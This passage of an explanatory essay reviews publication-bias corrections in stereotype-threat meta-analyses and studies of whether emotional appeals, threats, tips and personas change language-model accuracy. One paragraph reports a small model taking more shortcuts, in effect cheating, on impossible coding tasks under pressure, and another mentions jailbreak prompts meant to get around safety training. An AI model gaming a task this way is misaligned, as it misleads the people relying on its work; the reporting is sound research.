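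Zigerell (2017) reanalysed Nguyen and Ryan's data in *Potential Publication Bias in the Stereotype Threat Literature* and found that the less precise studies had larger effects. Four methods of correcting for possible publication bias produced quite different results.

Shewach and colleagues estimated how much stereotype threat would matter in a real exam. When they excluded conditions that would not occur in an admissions or employment test, 45 samples with 3,532 people remained, or about 78 per sample, and the average effect shrank from −0.31 to −0.14. In a small group of studies with real tests or incentives to do well, the effect ranged from zero to −0.14. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, and Tomeh and Sackett note that correcting for it shrank the −0.14 estimate further.

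Shewach and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.31 between settings. If these effects follow a bell curve, threat would raise scores in about a third of settings. In PsyPost's *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat range from negligible to small*, Shewach adds that threat may still affect individual test-takers and that fewer than 10% of the studies gave people an incentive to try hard. There is therefore little evidence about exams that matter to the people taking them.

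### How researchers look for missing studies

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with effect size on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis. The most precise studies are at the top. If all the studies estimate the same effect and none are missing, the large studies should lie close to the average and the small ones should scatter more widely but evenly to both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with null or positive effects went unpublished, one lower corner will be emptier than the other. In the published studies Schreier plotted, the precise ones lay evenly around zero. Among the less precise ones, significant results appeared only on the side where threat lowers scores.

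Egger's regression tests for this pattern by fitting a line that predicts effect size from standard error. Schreier's line was

$$d = 0.31 - 1.95 \times \mathrm{SE}.$$

The line predicts an effect of about −0.28 for a study with 45 women, which has a standard error of about 0.30. For a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero, it predicts an effect of +0.31. Taken literally, this would mean that threat improves women's scores.

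Trim-and-fill uses the lopsidedness of the plot to calculate a corrected average. The analyst first estimates how many studies are missing from the emptier side by comparing how far the points on each side lie from the average. The analyst then removes that many of the most extreme studies from the crowded side, recalculates the average, and repeats the process until the estimated number of missing studies stops changing. Finally, the analyst puts the removed studies back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the other side. If the trimmed average is −0.05, for example, a study at −0.75 gets a partner at +0.65. The corrected average includes both the real and the imaginary studies. In Flore and Wicherts's data, this changed the effect from −0.22 to −0.07, according to Schreier.

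A selection model instead estimates how much less likely a non-significant result was to appear than a significant one. Schreier's model estimated that a non-significant result was 64% as likely to appear as a significant one, but the data were also consistent with the two being equally likely (p = 0.53). The same published studies showed a strongly lopsided funnel plot but no clear sign of selection by significance.

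### Why the corrections disagree

Each of these methods detects a different sign of bias, but those signs can have other causes. A funnel plot, for example, can be lopsided because small and large studies examined different things. Small studies often take place in laboratories, where researchers can use a strong cue and a hard test, while large ones often take place in schools. In Schreier's data, 90% of the combinations restricted to laboratory studies gave a significant average, compared with about 20% of those restricted to studies in classrooms and other everyday settings. If threat is stronger in laboratories, a correction based on the funnel plot will remove part of a real effect.

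Trim-and-fill also assumes that the missing studies are the ones with the most extreme unwelcome results. But researchers may be more likely to shelve a dull result near zero, in which case the method can correct too little. When true effects vary as much as they seem to here, it can also add imaginary studies to correct for an asymmetry unrelated to publication. The weakness of Egger's regression is that it extrapolates beyond any real data to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study.

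Selection models do not rely on study size, so they do not confuse differences between laboratories with the effects of small samples. But they are designed to detect missing non-significant results, and no study is missing if researchers made a null result significant by choosing a favourable analysis. These models also need many studies to give a clear answer.

Meta-analysts also make choices that can change the result. Schreier ran 1,632 versions of a meta-analysis, each with a different combination of studies and methods, such as only unadjusted scores or only university students. The average effects ranged from −0.86 to +0.39, and 53.8% were significant. The most extreme averages came mainly from versions with few studies. The selection of studies also varies between reviews, and only 29 of the 77 works Schreier included appeared in a 2021 meta-analysis on the same subject.

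We can check the corrections against large preregistered experiments, which do not depend on guesses about missing studies. Trim-and-fill's estimate of −0.07 for schoolgirls was close to the later result from Dutch classrooms. Egger's regression was less accurate. For a study as precise as the international replication with 822 women, Schreier's line predicts an effect of about +0.17, above the replication's entire 95% interval.

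## Do emotional appeals, threats and rewards make a model more accurate?

Emotional appeals, threats and rewards usually don't make a model much more accurate. The best-known claim, that adding an emotional sentence to a prompt improves performance by 115%, depends on picking the best of several sentences. Larger tests have since found average changes of about one percentage point, in either direction. A few elaborate prompts changed one model's score by much more, but they also included a lot of content that wasn't emotional.

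### Where the 115% comes from

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ended prompts with phrases that psychologists would expect to motivate people, a method they called EmotionPrompt. The 11 phrases include "This is very important to my career" and "You'd better be sure", as well as longer encouragements to take pride in one's work. They tested the phrases on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, using 24 fairly simple tasks from a collection called Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. Each task is a type of problem, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

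Li and colleagues tested prompts written by people and prompts generated by a program called APE. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench. A BIG-Bench score of 0 is equivalent to random guessing, and 100 is the level of a human expert. The table gives the average scores of the six models, with the relative gain in brackets.

| BIG-Bench prompts | No phrase | Average of the 11 phrases | Best phrase for each model |
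|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 (+4%) | 11.92 (+17%) |
| Generated by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 (+118%) | 7.47 (+213%) |

The 115% is the average of the two gains in the last column, 17% and 213%. The same calculation on the four sets of Instruction Induction results gives the other headline figure, 8%. Both figures therefore use the best phrase for each model, and picking the best of 11 inflates the gain. The 213% is also large partly because the models scored only 2.39 with the APE prompts, barely above guessing, so a rise of five points more than tripled the score. Even with the best phrases, the models did worse on the APE prompts than on the human-written prompts with no phrase added.

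In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the gain using the average of all the phrases. They found a relative gain of 4.42% on BIG-Bench, which is less than half a point on the 100-point scale, and 2.58% across all the benchmarks.

However, both of these figures match only the results for human-written prompts. With the APE prompts, the average phrase still more than doubled the score, so choosing the best phrase cannot fully explain the gain. About three quarters of that increase came from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Perhaps the APE prompts were so poor that almost any extra instruction helped. Adding an unemotional phrase, "Let's think step by step", raised the score on the same prompts from 2.39 to 3.44, which gives this idea some support but leaves part of the gain unexplained.

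Some of the 11 phrases also do more than appeal to emotion. The best one on BIG-Bench asks the model for a confidence score and a brief explanation of its main reasons, and mentions the user's career only at the end. Any improvement may have come from the request for reasons. The best phrase on Instruction Induction was the plain sentence about the user's career, which did poorly on BIG-Bench. We would expect the best phrase to differ between the two sets of tasks if the rankings were largely due to luck, although the tasks also differ in difficulty.

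Li and colleagues described the improvement as consistent across all six models. But on Instruction Induction, using human-written prompts without worked examples, the phrases on average lowered the scores of three models, including GPT-4 (from 80.75% to 78.96%), and raised the scores of the other three.

Judging a phrase by a single measure can also be misleading. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models into false statements, one phrase raised the share of truthful answers from the model Vicuna from 77% to 100% but reduced the share that provided any information from 32% to 1%.

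### A replication with 750 checked questions

Vaugrante and colleagues then ran their own tests on 750 questions, 150 from each of five benchmarks covering common sense, science, arithmetic, multi-step reasoning and trick questions. They picked the questions by hand because benchmarks contain many faulty ones. In CommonsenseQA, for example, 10.9% of the questions had punctuation errors.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model answered every question once without additions and once with a phrase drawn at random from EmotionPrompt's list. The researchers left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the problem. The models had to write their final answer after a fixed marker. The researchers graded the answers with text-matching rules, used GPT-4o for unclear cases, and double-checked the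 results by hand. They finished within 12 days in June 2024 because companies can change a model without announcing it.

The emotional phrases raised accuracy by an average of 1%, which was not significant (p = 0.74). The largest gain was 8.7 percentage points, for the smaller Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA, and it was not significant either (p = 0.16).

If one model answers 150 questions and gets about 70% right, a difference has to reach roughly ten points to be significant. The pooled comparison, with 4,500 answers in each condition, is much more sensitive. It would detect a difference of about 1.7 points if the models were right about 80% of the time. That is enough to rule out a dramatic gain but not a gain of half a point. The replication agrees quite well with the averages in the original paper, as Vaugrante and colleagues point out, but conflicts with that paper's headline claim.

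Drawing phrases at random from the list measures their average effect. One of the phrases could still improve accuracy, but only a test on new questions would show it.

Vaugrante and colleagues tested other popular techniques in the same way, including expert roles. Only Re-Reading, in which the prompt repeats the question, produced a significant improvement, and it helped only the two Llama 3 models. "Let's think step by step" made no difference on average, although earlier researchers had reported a gain of about 36%. A failed replication on new models does not always mean that the original result was wrong. Newer models often reason in steps without being told to, so the instruction may have worked on older models and then become redundant.

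This possibility matters for EmotionPrompt too, because the 2024 tests left out most of the models Li and colleagues had used. The journal version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), added two of them, Vicuna and BLOOM, and the Rephrase-and-Respond technique. It again reports no significant differences for nearly all the techniques.

### Threats and tips

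Another popular idea is that models perform better when offered a reward or threatened. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, a Wharton School report, using 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro.

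They compared a baseline prompt with eight additions to it. Some were a single sentence, such as "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!", an offer of a thousand or a trillion dollars for a correct answer, or EmotionPrompt's sentence about the user's career. Of the two longer ones, the first was an email stating that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in 100 out of 100 trials. The second told the model that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that it would receive a billion dollars for doing well.

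The researchers asked each of five models every question 25 times with each prompt. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They repeated the questions because, at the setting they used, a model can give a different answer each time. For GPQA, this came to 4,950 answers per prompt and model. But answers to the same question tend to be similar, so these are still data on only 198 questions.

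Testing eight additions on five models and two benchmarks gives 80 comparisons with the baseline. If no addition had any effect, about four would be significant by chance. Meincke and colleagues found 15. This looks like more than chance, but the eight comparisons for a given model share one baseline, so an unusually high or low baseline score can make several of them significant at once. Fourteen of the 15 involved the two Gemini models, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini showed any significant difference. Most of the significant effects were small. With the sentence about the user's career, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's GPQA score differed from the baseline by four points (interval 1.4 to 6.5).

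In two larger exceptions, the email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on GPQA. The researchers read the answers and found that the models were responding to the email instead of the question. Such replies would be useless to a user, but the lower scores do not show that the threat made the models worse at engineering or science.

The other exception was the story about the mother's cancer, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost ten points. This is too large to dismiss as noise between runs. With 2,500 answers per prompt, that noise has a standard error of at most 1.4 points, and a ten-point difference would be significant even after a strict correction for 80 comparisons. But the prompt combines an expert role, a reward, a threat and a hint to check one's work, so we cannot tell which part helped. The other models showed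 no comparable gain, and Meincke and colleagues call the effect a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Do single questions really swing by 36 points?

Meincke and colleagues also found that the additions greatly changed accuracy on individual questions, even where the overall score barely moved. On GPQA, the biggest gain was 36 percentage points and the biggest loss was 28. On MMLU-Pro, the biggest gain was 28 points and the biggest loss was 35. They concluded that a prompt can help or harm on a particular question, but nobody can predict which.

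Swings of this size can easily happen by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly whichever prompt it gets. With 25 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} \approx 0.14,$$

or 14 percentage points. A gain of 36 points means nine more correct answers out of 25, and for such a question it will occur by luck in about 8 of every 1,000 comparisons. That makes it rare in any one comparison, but the GPQA test contained 8 × 5 × 198 = 7,920 of them. Chance differences are smaller on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. Still, if only one comparison in ten involved a question of the 50% kind, we would expect about six gains of 36 points or more from additions that did nothing.

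So the largest swings are weak evidence that the prompts affected individual questions, but they don't rule it out. Some of the losses are probably real, because a model that discusses an email will miss questions it could otherwise answer. A simple check would be to run the baseline twice and see how much scores on individual questions change when the prompt stays the same. Researchers could also run the questions with the biggest swings another 25 times to see whether the swings persist.

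This noise also affects methods that choose an emotion for each question, because they have to separate it from real differences between questions.

### Encouragement against threats

*EmotionPrompt* reported that encouraging phrases improve performance, and *NegativePrompt* (2024) reported the same for negative emotional phrases, although threats might be expected to harm it. But praise might instead lower accuracy by encouraging a model to please the user, and threats might lower it because models learned from text by people who do worse under stress.

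In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set out four hypotheses in advance and tested five frontier models from 2026 on four reasoning benchmarks. They collected 28,000 answers: 12,000 after positive wording, 12,000 after negative wording and 4,000 after neutral prompts. The positive and negative wording came in three strengths.

Questions differ greatly in difficulty, and differences between questions accounted for about half of the variation in this experiment's results. The models answered the same questions with each kind of wording, so each question can be compared with itself, which removes that variation. If the 24,000 answers to emotional prompts had come from unrelated questions, the 95% interval for the difference between positive and negative wording would have been about ±0.8 points. The paired comparison narrowed it to less than ±0.4 points.

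Accuracy was 0.04 percentage points higher with positive wording than with negative wording (interval −0.34 to 0.42, p = 0.91). Earlier work on praise and stress reported differences of two to five points. This result rules out an average difference that large across these models and tasks, though strong effects in opposite directions in different models could still cancel out.

We also need to compare the emotional prompts with a neutral condition, as with the reminders in the studies of Asian women. The neutral prompts scored 88.9%, and both kinds of emotional wording scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower. Each difference would be significant on its own (p ≈ 0.02), but p rose to about 0.06, just above the usual threshold, after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses.

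Emotional wording may still reduce accuracy. The uncorrected p-value implies an interval from roughly −2.5 to −0.2 points, so a small loss is more plausible than any gain. The models got about 11% of questions wrong with neutral prompts, so a loss of 1.3 points would increase their errors by about an eighth.

Joshi and colleagues suspect that the extra words simply distract the model. A control with irrelevant but unemotional text supported this explanation, but they label that analysis exploratory because they added the control after seeing the main result. The explanation also fits the Wharton result, in which the most distracting addition caused the clearest harm.

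They also conclude that a larger test does not support the original claim of 8% to 115% improvement. This experiment could not have shown a 115% improvement, because a model that already scores 88.9% can improve by at most 12.5% in relative terms. The 8% figure is a fairer comparison, because it would have meant a gain of about seven points, which this experiment would easily have detected.

### Other emotions and tones

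In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that express the user's emotions rather than prompts meant to motivate the model. They put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o.

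The researchers tested four models with six emotions on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The largest change in accuracy was a drop of 1.8 points, for GPT-OSS with an angry sentence, and the largest gain was 0.45 points. When the researchers paraphrased the questions themselves, accuracy fell in every case, and by six to eight points in the versions expressing surprise. Paraphrasing can change the problem as well as its tone, so an experiment on emotion has to leave the question unchanged.

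The effects varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. No emotion was consistently best there, and the same emotion could help one model and harm another. Emotional context may be more relevant to such questions than to arithmetic.

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, put 50 questions to GPT-4o in five tones from very polite to very rude. The model scored 84.8% with very rude prompts, four points higher than with very polite ones, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*. That difference is equivalent to two questions out of 50. Repeating the same questions would make the scores more stable, but it would not show whether the result holds for other questions.

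In a follow-up also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) found that changing the tone caused small but significant shifts in some models and large swings in others, and that the effect differed between subjects. This counts against the idea that tone never matters, but it also weakens any general advice to be rude, since the effect depends on the model. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel*, which graded answers on depth and coherence as well as accuracy, found that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable.

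Two further experiments measured models' behavior rather than their accuracy. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to decisions in healthcare, law and finance that models were supposed to make by fixed rules. The stories had almost no effect (h = 0.003, where h measures the difference between two proportions). If a model approved half of all cases, an effect this size would change its approval rate by about 0.15 percentage points.

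Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, found a larger change in a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Usman gave it coding tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, then followed up in one of eight tones, with 20 runs for each. The model took more shortcuts under pressure. A test of accuracy could not have detected this because no honest solution existed. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used one small model and few runs, but a cue that leaves accuracy unchanged may still affect whether a model cheats.

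## Does giving a model a persona change how well it answers?

A persona can change a model's score, sometimes by a lot. Some older models became much less accurate when a prompt told them they belonged to a particular social group. Expert roles, such as "You are a mathematician", don't reliably improve accuracy on factual questions and reduce it in several small models, even though they are standard prompting advice.

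### Social identities

Personas based on social identities are the closest parallel to stereotype threat, because they name groups that people hold stereotypes about. Gupta and colleagues tested 19 such personas, covering race, religion, gender, disability and politics, on 24 sets of questions: 22 from MMLU, one testing reasoning about sport, and one asking for short programs. Their main results are for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They gave it each persona in three wordings and ran each wording three times.

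They compared the identities with two baseline personas, "Human" and "Average Human", and also ran the questions with no persona. GPT-3.5 did about as well with the human persona as with none, so a persona instruction did no detectable harm by itself. But with the physically disabled and religious personas, its accuracy was on average more than 35% lower than with the human persona. This drop is relative, so a score of 60% with the human persona, for example, would fall below 39% with the religious one. The largest drop was 69%, for the religious persona on college chemistry.

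The pattern doesn't match the research on people very well. GPT-3.5 scored highest of all with the woman persona, although women are the group that psychologists have studied most. With the African persona, accuracy fell significantly on only four of the 24 sets.

Gupta and colleagues report that 80% of the personas showed bias, meaning a drop on at least one set of questions. That standard is easy to meet, because a persona that had no effect would still have about a 46% chance of showing at least one significant drop in 24 independent tests. But chance cannot explain the worst results, which came from the physically disabled, religious and atheist personas. Each did significantly worse on at least 20 of the 24 sets.

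The instructions probably contributed to the gap. One was to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and refusals made up 58% of the errors with the physically disabled persona. The researchers tried adding instructions not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as competent as any human, but none of these helped much. The gap shrank considerably when they gave the persona a relevant job, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, so GPT-3.5 could evidently answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong.

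### Do later models show the same drops?

Gupta and colleagues also tested 12 of the personas on three other models, with one wording and a single run. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy differed significantly from the human baseline for five of the 12, but the differences were small. Llama 2 did worse with ten of them. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse with all 12, and the drops were larger than in the June version, so an update can make the problem worse.

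The 2025 experiments described earlier found much smaller effects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 100% with Suresh's personas, and *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* reported negligible differences on MMLU. However, Suresh varied socioeconomic status, not disability or religion, and the questions may have been too easy to reveal a small effect. These results make a 35% drop in a current model seem unlikely, but the experiments didn't repeat the original test.

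The user's identity can also affect how well a model answers. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on drug-safety cases varied with the social identity given in the prompt, which was apparently the user's. Accuracy rose for many identities when the researchers excluded cases in which the model had cited identity as a reason for its answer. We would expect that rise if those answers were mostly wrong, so it doesn't tell us whether identity also affected the remaining cases.

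There is also direct evidence that a persona's effect on one model may not carry over to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 personal attributes shifted the choices of small open models. They estimated how training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then checked whether the pattern in one model helped to predict the pattern in another. For OLMo-3, the model with the clearest pattern, estimates from its own answers predicted the effects on new questions significantly better than estimates from any of six other models. Rewording the prompt also made earlier estimates less useful. The study covered opinions and decisions rather than questions with correct answers, but there is no obvious reason to expect effects on accuracy to carry over better.

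Any change of wording can change a model's score, whether or not it mentions a social group. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) therefore compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets, so rewording alone does not explain the personas' effect. But *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance too, even in the largest models tested. To show that a stereotype caused a drop, a researcher would need to compare the social identity with equally irrelevant details that carry no stereotype.

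### Two versions of a study of 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues reached opposite conclusions in the first and final versions of *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, the best-known study of roles. In the first version, from November 2023, they tested 162 roles on three models and concluded that interpersonal roles, such as "friend", consistently improved performance. In the final version, they tested nine models and found that no role was significantly better than using none.

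The final version uses 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. The roles include 112 occupations, such as lawyer and blacksmith, and 50 relationships. Each role appeared in four wordings, which told the model either that it was, for example, a lawyer or that it was talking to one. The control prompt contained only the question and a short instruction on how to answer. The researchers combined the results with a mixed-effects regression, which estimates each role's average effect while accounting for some models being better overall.

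None of the 162 roles was significantly better than the control. Even if every role were useless, we would expect about four to be significantly better by luck, although roles that share a control tend to succeed or fail together. Most roles had no significant effect in any given model, and some lowered accuracy. The two Qwen2.5 models in the main analysis were insensitive to all 162 roles.

Matching the role to the subject raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 2,410. The gain is statistically significant but of little practical use.

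Zheng and colleagues do not explain why their conclusion changed. The number of roles stayed the same and the number of questions hardly changed, so the most likely reason is the change in models. Eight of the nine came out after the first version of the paper. Perhaps roles helped some older models and newer ones no longer need them, as may have happened with "Let's think step by step". Or the gain may never have been general, since three models are too few to show what models do on average.

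One result in the final version could still give the impression that roles are powerful. If someone picks the best role separately for each question, accuracy improves significantly. But this requires knowing the correct answers, and it is an extreme case of reporting the best of several cues. Suppose that the model gets a question wrong by default, and that each role has an independent 2% chance of tipping it to the right answer. The chance that at least one of 162 roles succeeds is

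$$1 - 0.98^{162} \approx 0.96.$$

Zheng and colleagues therefore tried to predict the best role without looking at the answers, for example by choosing the role most similar to the question or training a separate model to choose. Most of these methods were barely better than picking a role at random, and with Qwen they were worse.

The models had to reply with only the number of an option, so this test could not have detected any benefit from a role that makes a model work through a problem more carefully. Vaugrante and colleagues let models reason before answering and found no significant gain from expert roles either.

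### When an expert persona lowers accuracy

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that personas help with some tasks and harm others. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 12 personas, each in three lengths. The shortest version of the mathematics persona is "You are a mathematician", and the longest is a paragraph about rigour, areas of expertise and common mistakes. They tested the personas on six models, all far weaker than current frontier models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, the somewhat larger Mixtral-8x7B, and two small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

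On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and to 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B. With about 14,000 questions, a drop of 3.6 points means roughly 500 more wrong answers, far too many to be luck in the choice of questions. Refusals cannot explain the drop either, because the researchers counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the next word as the model's answer.

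Hu and colleagues tested whether the persona's expertise matters or whether any persona would have the same effect. They compared the persona matched to each subject with the average of all 12 personas, most of which are unrelated to that subject. They also tried leaving the system prompt, where a developer puts instructions ahead of the user's message, empty. The table gives the MMLU accuracy of the five models in this comparison.

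| Model | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not reported | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Every model did worse with personas. The matched persona did better than the average persona in two models, worse in two and the same in one, so a persona's expertise made no consistent difference on this test. Deleting Llama's default system prompt lowered its score by 4.4 points, which shows how sensitive this kind of measurement can be.

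There are two other reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, for two of MMLU's four subject areas, social sciences and "other", the matched persona described a helpful assistant rather than an expert. In the data behind the table, Qwen's accuracy with matched personas fell only in those two areas and did not change in science or the humanities. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Hu and colleagues report losses in all four areas. Second, Llama's accuracy in social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A score below chance suggests that the persona disrupted how the model chose between answer letters, for instance by making it favour one of them, and is little evidence of what the model knows about social science.

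### Refusing attacks and writing longer answers

Hu and colleagues report benefits mostly in other kinds of task. On JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get around safety training, a "safety monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. The test used only 79 prompts, so this gain of 17.7 points is 14 more refusals. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 33 points. Refusals also rose on two larger benchmarks, but by less: 4.8 and 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

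The persona probably made the model more cautious. But all three benchmarks contain harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To show that the persona improved the model's judgement, the researchers would also need to count how often it refused harmless requests. The two reasoning models refused almost nothing with or without a persona, which Hu and colleagues attribute to training that had removed their safety behaviour.

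For written answers, they used MT-Bench, in which another model grades replies from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores in five of its eight categories, including science (+0.60) and extracting information from text (+0.65), and lowered them in coding (−0.65), humanities and mathematics. However, each category has only ten questions. Mistral's score on one probability problem fell from 9 to 1.5 with the mathematics persona, and a change that large can move a category's average by as much as 0.75. Qwen's coding scores were 7.40 ± 0.58 without the persona and 6.75 ± 1.0 with it, so this difference could easily be noise.

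Hu and colleagues think this pattern arises because personas strengthen habits from the later stages of training, such as tone, format and refusal, but interfere with facts learned earlier. They used this idea to build PRISM, a system that learns when persona-like behaviour is useful and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. It kept Qwen's MMLU accuracy at 71.7% and raised its MT-Bench average from 7.56 to 7.76. Selective use seems sensible, although this result doesn't show whether the explanation is right.

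### Newer models on real requests

Most people don't use expert roles for multiple-choice questions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role and a task. They rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role, such as "as a data scientist". Both versions included the same requirements that a program could check, such as a length of exactly eight sentences. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are much closer to the current frontier than the models in the other studies of expert roles.

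All eight models followed the checkable requirements less often when given a role. The drop was 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 29 for Gemini 3 Flash. Adjusting for length, in case longer answers broke more rules, made almost no difference. The models had most trouble with requirements about the answer's content, and less with those about its outer structure.

But with a role, most of the models wrote answers with more expert depth, according to a grading model that checked them against a list of criteria. Scores rose by 10.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 for GPT-5.4, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve (−0.2). Without a role, one model answered a request about detecting sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries by describing a generic prediction method. When the prompt included "as a data scientist", the same model suggested ways to handle rare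 cases and warned that giving a lot of fluid could be dangerous for patients with brain injuries.

The gain in depth is fairly credible, because it remained after adjustment for length, and three human graders agreed well with the grading model on this measure. It also appeared when other companies' models did the grading. For factual correctness, the direction of the effect depended on which model did the grading. Ji and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a role changes what models write, but not that it makes them right more often. They also cite *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy* (Basil and colleagues, 2025), which reports a test by several of the Wharton researchers who studied threats and tips.

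Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found that expert roles made answers deeper but less clear, a trade-off that a single quality score would hide. Roles worked best for requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology. The plain prompt was better for explanations of concepts in law, finance or science.

### How one word can change an answer

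In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) studied what happens inside a model when the persona changes, which scores alone don't show. They used MMLU questions and three very small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their prompts differed in only one word, as in "Asian student", "good student" or "bad student".

Activation patching means copying part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. The researchers picked questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another. They recorded each component's activity during the correct run. Then they repeated the incorrect run, replacing one component's activity with the recorded version and letting the rest of the model run as usual. If the correct answer became more likely, that component must account for some of the difference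 between the personas.

To measure this, they used the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each option before converting them into probabilities:

$$\Delta_r = \left[\,l_{\text{correct}}(P) - l_{\text{correct}}(C)\,\right] - \left[\,\bar{l}(P) - \bar{l}(C)\,\right],$$

where *P* is the patched run, *C* is the original incorrect run, and the bar denotes the average over all four options. The second bracket removes changes that raise or lower every option equally.

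The components that stood out in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model were the early multi-layer perceptrons, which process each word position separately, and the middle attention layers, which move information between positions. Patching the first perceptron layer only at the persona word had nearly as much effect as patching it at every position. The early layers affected the output only through later layers. So the model seems to turn the persona word into a richer internal description almost immediately, which the middle layers then use when choosing an answer.

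Part of this follows from the design, because if two prompts differ in one word, any difference in how the model processes them has to start at that word. The experiment adds information about which layers pass that difference on.

Poonia and Jain also found that copying activity from runs with a neutral persona into runs with an "Asian" or "white" persona restored correct answers, which they interpret as removing bias. But they had chosen questions that the model got right with the neutral persona and wrong with the other persona, so copying could hardly have made the answers worse. Copying in the opposite direction, on questions that the model got right only with the "Asian" persona, might appear to help just as much.

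The effects on accuracy were also tiny. On average, the probability of the correct answer was 0.27 percentage points lower with negative descriptions, such as "bad student", than with positive ones. Personas based on race or colour showed no consistent pattern. Patching can trace how a persona changed an answer in these small models, but it has not yet explained the much larger drops in GPT-3.5.

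## When is "it depends" a good answer to a failed replication?

"It depends" is a good answer when it names a condition that researchers can check without looking at the scores, and when that condition correctly predicts new results. Many real effects occur only under narrow conditions. An antibiotic cures bacterial infections but not viral ones, so a trial on people with flu would wrongly suggest that it does nothing. But anyone who looks for conditions after a null result can usually find one that fits the existing results.

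### The defence of stereotype threat

In early 2026, a newsletter with more than 10,000 readers republished an essay by the psychologist Michael Inzlicht under the title "The Downfall of Stereotype Threat". Inzlicht had studied stereotype threat before coming to doubt it, and had just received an award partly for that work. Murphy, who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, published a reply.

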